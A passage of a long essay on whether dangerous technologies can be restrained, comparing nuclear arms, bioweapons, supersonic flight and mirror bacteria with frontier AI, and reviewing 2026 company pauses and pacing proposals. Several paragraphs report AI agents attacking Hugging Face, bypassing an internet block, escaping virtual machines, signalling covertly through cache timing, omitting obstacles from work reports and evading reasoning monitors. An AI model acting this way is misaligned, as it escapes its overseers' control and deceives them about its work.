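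Much of this restraint came from bargaining. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and threatened to withdraw support from South Korea and Taiwan if they built bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections and received help with civilian nuclear power. Inspection was practical because a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are made in large, expensive plants. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa, by contrast, dismantled its six bombs around 1990.

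The treaty mostly restrained countries that did not yet have the weapon, while the superpowers went on building until they had more than 60,000 warheads between them. In 1946 the United States had proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that most researchers who apply this history to AI treat it as a warning. It cites one team's conclusion that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Beijing made much the same complaint about Amodei's slowdown plan.

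The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them for every country that joined. President Nixon's government had little use for them, because germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and nuclear weapons already deterred attack. It also had reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the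 programme existed in 1992, about two decades after the convention was signed. The convention has never had inspectors. Inspection would be difficult in any case, because a vaccine factory and a weapons plant use similar equipment.

### The supersonic airliner

In 1963, a year after Britain and France agreed to develop Concorde, President Kennedy announced that the United States would build a supersonic passenger aircraft. Supporters argued that if America stopped, Europeans and Soviets would take the market. The public could judge part of the harm in advance, because for six months in 1964 the government flew military jets over Oklahoma City, producing more than 1,200 sonic booms and thousands of complaints. Campaigners also objected to the cost and to possible damage to the ozone layer. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to end the funding, and Boeing never finished its prototype.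 Two years later, the aviation authorities banned civil supersonic flight over American land.

The rivals did build their aircraft. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and their sales never repaid the cost of development, so the United States lost little by stopping. The American ban on overland supersonic flight was one reason for Concorde's poor sales, because airlines could not fly it at full speed between New York and Los Angeles. A country with a large enough market can therefore weaken a rival's reason to continue by restricting a technology at home. The ban had lasted more than half a century when President Trump ordered the aviation authorities to repeal it in June 2025.

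### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. Biologists can already make some of the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in *Science* against building a whole bacterium from them. Such a "mirror" bacterium might escape the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. Several of the scientists had earlier regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by scientists in Singapore, points out that much of the case against mirror bacteria is extrapolation, and nobody can confirm the worst dangers without creating the organism.

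Institutions have responded quickly, given that the group put the danger at least a decade away. In March 2026 a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high", and UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked for a worldwide moratorium. On 20 July the Trump administration barred scientists from using federal money to create mirror organisms. The ban is a single footnote in the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and according to another footnote, stopping privately funded work would need further legislation. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Scientists met again in Singapore at the end of September to work on recommendations, but there was still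 no binding global ban.

Nobody has defected, but nobody could have built a mirror bacterium by then, and it would have hardly any practical use. The case is therefore better evidence that scientists can give up one of their own goals than that anyone can resist a profitable technology. Deciding how early to stop is harder, because some of the research that improves medicines containing right-handed amino acids also brings a mirror organism closer. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one of these amino acids.

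RAND's July 2026 strategy, *Mirror Life*, recommends preventing the creation of mirror organisms because the knowledge to make and modify them could spread quickly once one existed. It also recommends working openly with competitors. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, secrecy would not work because the materials are available worldwide, and an agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

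### Two bans that failed

In 1899 the governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, which lasted while there was little to gain by breaking it. An American delegate, William Crozier, had argued against a permanent ban because balloons might one day become accurate enough to shorten wars and spare lives. Germany, France and Russia were among the powers that refused to sign the ban's renewal in 1907. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs by hand on Ottoman forces in Libya, and within a few years both sides in the First World War were bombing cities.

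The limits on submarine warfare failed because a submarine that obeyed them lost the concealment that made it useful. Under rules that the main naval powers accepted in the 1930s, a submarine had to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. To do this it had to surface, and it had no room for the crew of a large ship. On the first day of Britain's war in 1939, a German submarine captain sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, against his orders, and Germany abandoned the rules over the following months. The United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor. The judges at Nuremberg later found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules, but they did not base his sentence on these violations, because the British and American navies had done much the same.

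### Restraint that historians miss or imagine

Estimates of how often restraint works can be too high or too low. Maas stresses that researchers undercount it. Museums and history books record weapons that were built, but a weapon that a committee rejected may survive only in a file, perhaps a secret one, and people forget that anybody wanted it. Scholars have added to the problem by studying mainly technologies on the rise, which *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of studies, calls "innovation bias".

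But researchers can mistake a technology's failure for restraint. Maas cites electric cars, which had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s. He thinks they lost it because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries explain the loss at least as well. He also cites Project Westford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit. The air force put the needles up in 1963, then lost interest because communications satellites worked better.

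Even a real decision to stop may achieve less than it seems to. The US government used cloud seeding as a weapon in Vietnam, then largely stopped funding it after a public outcry. Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology* describes early findings by the researcher Zahar Koretsky that small-scale seeding against drought continued. Before 1989, an outside observer would probably have counted Soviet biological weapons as a success for restraint, because the program continued in secret.

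Historians may overlook technologies that were never built, and they may mistake commercial failures for restraint. Correcting only one of these errors can make an estimate of how often restraint occurs less accurate. Nobody knows the real proportions, but suppose that of 100 dangerous technologies, people built 60, held back 20 out of caution and dropped 20 because they were unprofitable. If historians know about 90 per cent of the technologies that were built but only 30 per cent of the others, they will find 54 that were built and 12 that were not. If they count all 12 as restraint, they will estimate its rate at 18 per cent, close to the true figure of 20. If they count only the 6 real cases, their estimate falls to 9 per cent.

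To avoid overcounting, AI Impacts includes a case only if someone had a strong incentive to go ahead. But it searched only for cases where people resisted, so its three studies cannot show how often people give in. Both collections are most useful as evidence about what makes restraint work and against the claim that it never works.

### How AI compares

| Technology | Commercial value | Military value | Who could build it | Are the inputs visible? | Easy to copy? | Would people see harm in time? |
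|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Small at first, large within a decade | Some | A small research community | No | Yes | Uncertain |
| Cloned or edited babies | Modest | Almost none | Many clinics | No | Yes, with skill | Yes, one child at a time |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Very high | Dozens of states | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Biological weapons | None | Disputed | Dozens of states | No | Yes | Not if an infection spread widely |
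| Supersonic airliner | Doubtful | Little | Three or four builders | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria | Hardly any | Doubtful | Nobody yet | Partly | Yes, once one exists | Probably not |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High | A few companies, mostly American | Partly | Yes, for a finished model | Disputed |

AI's commercial value is the largest difference. Maas observes that people have found it easier to give up technologies that take a long time to develop and earn nothing along the way. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next. Korzekwa also expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear power stations could, so AI is more clearly tempting to develop than the technologies in his three cases. Recombinant DNA also became very valuable, but Berg's group asked for a moratorium before companies had invested in it, whereas companies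 have already invested heavily in AI.

Only nuclear weapons combine very high military value with widespread restraint, and most of the countries that held back were protected by an ally or feared angering one. A similar arrangement for AI might guarantee that countries that stay out of the race will be safe and share the benefits. The 1930s submarine rules show the danger of letting countries keep a technology while forbidding whatever makes it useful. A government that expected to use AI in war would probably not follow a rule that made it much less effective.

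Frontier AI is easier to restrain because it has few developers and they depend on advanced chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a short American pause could take advantage of the concentration of frontier development in the United States. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes controls similar to those on uranium, in which governments would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track chip production so that new chips could not go anywhere else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says such control is possible largely because making advanced chips is so complex and centralised, but warns that better algorithms could sharply reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Better methods have made uranium harder to control too. Gas centrifuges need roughly a fortieth to a fiftieth of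 the electricity that the older method, gaseous diffusion, used for the same enrichment, which makes a secret plant easier to hide.

Korzekwa also points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas anyone can see fairly early that a company is building a nuclear power station. In that respect, AI is closer to the Soviet drug factories. Copying adds to the difficulty, because a thief who steals a finished AI model needs only enough computers to run it, while one who steals a bomb design still needs the uranium.

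The main disagreement is over whether people would see the harm in time. Korzekwa found that opponents of nuclear power and challenge trials kept citing past disasters such as Fukushima, and thinks these "warning shots" may shape norms for decades. AI has now produced warning shots of its own, and one of them, the attack on Hugging Face, led OpenAI to pause part of its training. The record of other technologies is fairly encouraging if AI causes harm in stages. But if the first system to escape control leaves no chance to recover, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the closest comparison is mirror life, and nobody knows yet whether the effort to prevent mirror life will succeed.

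### Delay and permanent prohibition

No past case matches AI on every feature. Nuclear weapons come closest, because they had great military value and required inputs that outsiders could monitor. Restraint was widespread but incomplete. Having nine nuclear powers is far better than having 30, since most of the danger grows with the number of weapons and of people who control them, but nine uncontrolled superintelligences might be no better than 30. As Korzekwa argues, even restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough if a single system could endanger the whole world.

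Suppose each developer capable of building superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance per year of breaking a halt, independently of the others, and that a single breach defeats it. With five such developers, the halt has a 90 per cent chance of lasting two years and a 22 per cent chance of lasting thirty. With thirty developers, those chances fall to 55 per cent and about 0.01 per cent. Inspections and penalties could make the yearly chance of a breach much smaller, but cheaper computing and better algorithms would tend to increase the number of developers. The two-year figures are too low, since a developer far behind the leaders could not defeat a short pause.

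The history therefore gives much stronger evidence that a technology can be delayed than that it can be permanently prohibited. Berg's moratorium held without any law for long enough to work out precautions, and it ended as planned. The restraints that lasted for decades mostly concerned things that few people strongly wanted, such as cloned children and supersonic flights, or weapons for which governments had a substitute. None of these cases shows that governments could permanently forgo a technology as profitable and as militarily useful as AI. They do not show that it is impossible either, since governments have seldom tried, and informed people have underestimated restraint before, as Kennedy did in his forecast.

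A long halt would have to give countries something in return. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons, for example, could still build power stations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a moratorium with a similar exchange, in which people could keep using narrow AI in medicine and biology, and governments would permit more as researchers understood the systems better. The halt might last for decades, but governments could lift it once they had good reason to believe that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe.

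## Attempts to change the direction and pace of AI

A moratorium that still allows narrow AI in medicine slows one technology while others go ahead. Bostrom argued for this policy, called differential technology development, in *Existential Risks* (2002), an early survey of the ways humanity might die out. In biology, for example, he wanted to speed up vaccines, sensors and protective equipment, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

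### Protective and dangerous technologies

Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguished safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology less harmful, from defensive technologies, which protect people against it, and substitutes, which replace it. For coal power, carbon capture would be a safety technology, a sea wall would be a defensive technology, and a solar panel would be a substitute. For AI, the equivalents might be a training method that makes models more honest, software that repairs the flaws hackers use, and a narrow system that can design medicines but can't run a company.

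A protective technology helps most if it shortens the time between the arrival of a danger and a defence against it. Suppose engineered viruses become easy to make in ten years and a reliable defence takes thirteen, which leaves people exposed for three years. If all research goes 20 per cent faster, the viruses arrive in 8.3 years and the defence in 10.8, so the gap shrinks to 2.5 years. A project that brings the defence forward by two years and the viruses forward by one cuts the gap to two years, so it may be worth funding even though the danger comes sooner. A project with the opposite effects widens the gap to four years.

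Hardly anyone can estimate such shifts in advance, and many technologies are both protective and dangerous. Sandbrink and Gregory Koblentz warned in 2021 that research on vaccines carried by modified viruses could teach people how to make a virus evade immunity. They thought RNA vaccines posed much less of this risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a similar case in AI. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Alignment researchers did much of the early work. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The method made models better behaved and also easier to sell, and the sales helped to pay for more powerful ones.

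Computer security is even harder to classify. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, a number Amodei considers typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. A model that finds flaws for a system's owner can also find them for an attacker, so whether it protects people depends on who gets it first and how quickly owners fix the flaws.

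Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain network, argued for defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" can also stand for "decentralised" or "differential". Like Andreessen, he thinks technology has done enormous good and that delay does harm. But he wants people to favour technologies that make defence easier than attack, and he looks for them in four areas: large physical threats, disease, hacking and misinformation. He separates hacking from misinformation because people usually agree on who the attacker is in a hack but often disagree about what counts as misinformation.

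Buterin also prefers protection that doesn't depend on a central authority, so he and Bostrom can disagree about the same technology. For example, a surveillance network monitoring every biology laboratory in the world might prevent a plague. Bostrom discussed measures like this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as something that a sufficiently dangerous technology might make necessary, but Buterin would see whoever ran the network as another threat.

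### Changing what pays

A government that has decided which technologies it prefers still has to get companies to work on them. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assumes that researchers go where they expect the most profit. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), he, Philippe Aghion and two colleagues applied this assumption to clean and dirty energy. In simplified form, their result is

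profit from clean research / profit from dirty research = ease of research × price × market size × existing productivity

where each term on the right is the clean value divided by the dirty one. Because of the last term, research tends to tip one way or the other. If clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology and the other ratios are 1, clean research earns half as much, so researchers choose dirty technology and its lead grows. A subsidy that more than doubles the return on clean research reverses this. Once clean technology has overtaken its rival, researchers stay with it and the government can stop paying. This works only if the two kinds of energy are close substitutes.

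Solar power is the best-known example. According to Max Roser's figures for Our World in Data, solar panels cost $106 per watt in 1976 and 38 cents in 2019, after inflation, and the price fell by about 20 per cent each time the world's total capacity doubled. If solar power started at four times the price of coal power and got cheaper at that rate, capacity would have to double 6.2 times, or grow about 74-fold, before the prices met, and somebody would have to pay the difference until then. Governments, notably in Germany, Japan and China, paid much of the extra cost of solar power through temporary support that lasted for decades, and new solar plants now undercut new coal plants in many countries.

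AI may be harder to tip than the electricity market. Electricity is the same whether it comes from sunlight or coal, so customers will switch for a small saving. A safer AI model replaces a more capable one only if it can do the same work, and some of the abilities that make a model dangerous, such as working for days without supervision, are also what customers pay for. A good defensive system also leaves the dangerous model in existence, whereas solar farms push coal plants out of the market. A subsidy for safer AI would have to compete with very large expected profits and succeed within a few years. But companies already have some reason to make their products reliable, because customers don't want an agent that deletes files by mistake. Public money would probably make the most difference to research that matters only for systems that are not yet on sale.

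Acemoglu's theory applies better to the dispute about jobs. He and Pascual Restrepo argue in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* that companies put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into creating new tasks for them. In a 2020 study with Andrea Manera, they estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 per cent, but software and equipment at about 5 per cent. Congress could narrow that difference without deciding which AI models are dangerous.

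### Where governments could control the pace

Frontier AI depends on a few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips. A government can limit sales of the machines and chips, as the United States does with exports to China. It can also require licences for large data centres, or regulate the handful of companies that train frontier models. Controls on releases come last and do the least to slow development, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

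A very large training run is hard to hide. Suppose it requires 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and each chip in practice performs 4 × 10¹⁴ of them a second. Finishing in 90 days would take about 320,000 chips. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, they draw about 450 megawatts, nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Inspectors could find such a site from electricity records or satellite images. But if better methods cut the computation tenfold, 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts would be enough, and many ordinary data centres are that size.

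Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way for inspectors to check what a company's AI chips are doing. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the company would keep a record of its data and settings. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the training to check that the record was true. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a company used 1 per cent of its chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The scheme fails if the company has chips that inspectors don't know about, so governments would have to track chips from the factory onwards.

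Buterin's update, *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), contains a more drastic plan. He would first make companies and users legally liable for harm. If that were not enough, he would give governments the means to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working without weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so no country could exempt itself while shutting down its rivals. This answers the objection that pacing favours whoever runs it, but the three bodies would have great power over the world economy, and thieves or governments might learn to disable the lock.

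### What the companies stopped in 2026

No government has used such controls to slow AI across the industry, but the two leading companies slowed parts of their own work in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI said in August that it restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly and then reviewed the remaining work case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Many jobs involving Astra, its most powerful line of models, stayed paused until engineers could move them to safer systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it restarted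 its largest planned run on 28 August.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new safeguards add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of its training. If a company's supply of chips is fixed, it can do a sixth less of the affected work, equivalent to losing two months in every year. The safeguards may therefore slow OpenAI more than the two-week halt did, although they attracted much less attention.

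Anthropic had security incidents of its own. At the end of August it said it had paused its riskier training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. It had also halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders.

In September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a block on internet access and consulted another company's chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports an 11-day pause ending on 1 October. That count seems to begin with the incident on 20 September, but OpenAI announced the wider pause around 25 September, so much of the work may have stopped for only about a week.

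OpenAI resumed training with the live internet cut off. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the "offline world" of stored web pages in which agents now practise. While OpenAI was testing the new arrangements, its agents escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them. They also discovered how to signal to one another by changing the contents of a processor's cache and timing how long they took to load. OpenAI says it has fixed these weaknesses. The pause therefore led to safety work that the company might otherwise have put off, which is what advocates of pacing hope for. But OpenAI disclosed the restart only later in October, so for a time the public could not know whether the pause was still in force.

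OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in mid-November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which reviews the safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Both new models did about as well as September's GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. These comparisons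 are with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1. Even so, shelving GPT-6.1 delayed OpenAI's next frontier model by only a few weeks, and the model it then released was more capable but not clearly safer.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks, to January, though there had been no new incident. It also transferred more than 100 technical employees to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new frontier models, though it had updated its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given that American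 companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He thinks they lead China by 6 to 12 months, so the delay uses up 12 to 23 per cent of that lead, or less if smaller experiments make up some of the lost time.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would now use its chips for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Neither had any evidence, and outsiders cannot tell whether the pause was real without access to the company's training schedule.

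Both companies slowed some of their work without waiting for a law or treaty, and the setback was bearable. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", yet in November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

The narrower claim about pace, that nobody can slow the whole field, remains untested. Two weeks is about 4 per cent of a year, and no measure of AI progress is precise enough to detect so small a change. Each halt covered only part of a company's work. Anthropic's, the longest, began after OpenAI had resumed training, so the two companies never stopped their main training runs at the same time. To test the claim, all the leading companies would have to slow down for long enough that researchers could see the effect in the models' abilities.

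### The proposals and their status

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Under way at Anthropic and promised by OpenAI, with limits on access |
| Amodei's five principles | An outline for legislation, partly in use at Anthropic |
| Common limits based on perplexity | OpenAI's figures are public, but there is no agreed limit |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed in September, not legally enforceable |
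| US–China dialogue | An incident hotline, but no agreement on pace |

The main use of evaluators is to check whether companies keep their other promises. In September Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would have access like an employee's and check how a company trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. An evaluator inside OpenAI could have confirmed on 1 October that training had restarted. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but Mowshowitz says that neither it nor OpenAI has given them everything an employee would see, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. A company could also cite trade secrets to hide a breach, so any agreement would have to specify what evaluators may see.

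One of the five principles Amodei wants in American law also calls for evaluators. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it and could block it. Two further principles would control the pace of development, one by limiting recursive self-improvement and the other by making companies meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Amodei thinks states should mostly stay free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He says Anthropic already has one safety document written to satisfy a California law and another that it actually uses.

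To limit self-improvement, Amodei suggests that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. If a company otherwise needs 180 days to produce each generation of models, a 14-day wait reduces the number of generations per year by 7 per cent and a 90-day wait reduces it by a third. If AI shortened the work to 30 days, the reductions would be 32 and 75 per cent. However fast research became, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait up to 26. A waiting period would therefore restrain an intelligence explosion much more than it restrains today's research. But companies could keep using older models for research during the wait, or make each generation a larger step. The law would also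 have to define a new model when developers update their systems continually.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits based on a model's measured ability. Developers would pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are good enough, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor the models. GPT-6.2 Astra's skill at evading monitors suggests that this test would be hard to pass. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, which developers calculate from the average logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token (a word or part of a word). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave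 the correct token a probability of 40 per cent, and the later model 47 per cent. OpenAI expects further powerful abilities to appear at about 0.7, which would correspond to 50 per cent.

Companies cannot yet compare their scores. Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms add up to 760 for each. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.76, while one that uses 1,300 tokens scores 0.58 and looks more advanced. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but companies would also need to use the same test material, and OpenAI's comes from its private code.

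A second weakness, harder to repair, is that perplexity measures only what a model learns in pretraining. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki, who proposed the measure, wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, but he has not said where the first limit should be. The early reports named no other developer that had agreed to a limit.

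The White House accord is broader and weaker. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The companies promised to develop common safety standards but remain responsible for enforcing them. Altman has suggested that the companies discuss perplexity under the accord, which could turn a vague promise into a number outsiders could check.

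Washington and Beijing have only talked. Besides the hotline for AI incidents, they announced a dialogue in late September, with another exchange due by November. The hotline could keep an accident from turning into a military crisis, but neither government has to slow its companies down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, which goes much further than anything Amodei or OpenAI wants.

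### Can pacing serve speed?

Rao's motto for his accelerationist case adapts a military saying, "slow is smooth, smooth is fast", which means that people who hurry make mistakes and then lose time correcting them. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses give a rough idea of how much slowing down this could justify. If they had stopped all its work, OpenAI would have lost 25 days, or 7 per cent of a year. A company that avoided both pauses by working 5 per cent more slowly all year would have saved time, but one that worked 10 per cent more slowly would have lost time.

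The case for a slower pace is stronger if a serious accident would make governments shut down AI development. Suppose that work at full speed has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that leads to a five-year ban. The average loss is half a year of progress for every year of work. If working 20 per cent more slowly halves the chance, it loses 0.2 years of progress but saves an average of 0.25, so even someone who cared only about speed should accept the slower pace. This reasoning supports caution only when it saves at least as much progress as it loses. People who fear extinction want more caution than that, since nobody could make up the lost time after an extinction.

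Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* argues for preparing now without slowing down yet. They work at the Institute for Progress, which generally favours faster technological progress. They want the American government to develop ways to pace automated AI research, starting with measures that do little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. They think good preparation could even let AI progress faster and spread more widely than it does now. But a prepared government still has to decide when to act, and companies will object most strongly when their research is moving fastest.

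In September Alberto concluded that pacing "ain't happening" because Trump and Beijing had both rejected it, and governments have more power than AI companies. He has been right so far about legal limits. He underestimated how much companies would do voluntarily, though their halts have been too short to threaten anyone's position. If governments are as powerful as he argues, Trump and Xi could probably impose a slowdown as well as prevent one, and an accident that frightened them both might change their minds faster than written arguments would.

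Other critics think pacing could slow AI development as intended and still fail to prevent a disaster. Safety experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that Amodei's proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. The experts are right if researchers learn little in the extra time, because companies would then build the same unsafe system a year or two later. Amodei expects researchers to learn a great deal from today's models, but the first results are mixed. OpenAI made its training more secure during the autumn and then released a model that was harder to monitor.

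## How the debate came to be described as two camps

By autumn 2026 the head of a leading AI company was calling for a slowdown, and an essayist had made an accelerationist case for one. Many journalists and campaigners still describe the argument over AI as a contest between accelerationists and "doomers". That description comes from online slang and one dramatic week at OpenAI.

### Names for opponents

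Before the dispute over AI, people on internet forums in the 2000s used "doomer" for those who expected dwindling oil supplies to bring down industrial civilisation. "Decel", short for decelerationist, spread on Twitter among supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc). The movement's name plays on effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and who funded much of the early research on AI risk. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, Molly White describes e/acc supporters dismissing anyone who pointed out risks as a doomer or a decel. Accelerationists therefore chose their own name and popularised the names for their opponents, who rarely called themselves decels.

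The insults "doomer" and "decel" mean different things. A doomer forecasts grave danger from AI, while a decel wants to slow its development, and people can hold either view without the other. In January 2026 Amodei warned of grave dangers from AI but thought that slowing it substantially was untenable. The Amazon employees who feared for their jobs objected to the company's plans for AI without predicting a catastrophe. The word "doomer" also covers people who put the chance of extinction anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent, though they may want very different things from governments.

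### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board gave no examples. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

Because the board gave no full explanation, many reporters looked for an ideological one. Two of the departing directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and e/acc supporters celebrated Altman's return. The *Economist* described a split in the technology industry between "doomers" and "boomers". According to Citation Needed, the phrase "effective accelerationism" began to enter the mainstream at this time, and some people mistakenly treated the whole AI debate as a contest between the two movements.

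The story of two sides did not fit the people involved very well. Altman had signed the statement on extinction risk six months earlier. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted to remove him, regretted it within days, and in 2024 co-founded a company to build superintelligence. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days before Altman returned, favoured slowing AI down, but wrote that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events blamed a breakdown of trust, and said the board had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly misled the board, including about the company's safety procedures. If she is right, safety mattered, but mainly because the directors felt they could not rely on what he told them. The law firm's findings and Toner's account came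 out months later, after the story had spread.

### How researchers divide the debate

Researchers who study the debate do not agree on who the camps are. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines a disagreement among people who all want more control over AI. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who study the harm AI already does, who complained that the letter drew attention away from that harm and toward speculative dangers.

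Bristow and colleagues reviewed academic papers, press articles, open letters and social media posts to describe two stereotypes, which they call Ethics and Alignment, and then explained why real people do not fit them. The stereotypical Ethics member worries about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, while the stereotypical Alignment member worries about extinction. They also differ over inevitability. The Ethics member holds developers responsible for what they build, while the Alignment member thinks competition and geopolitics leave developers with limited control over the future.

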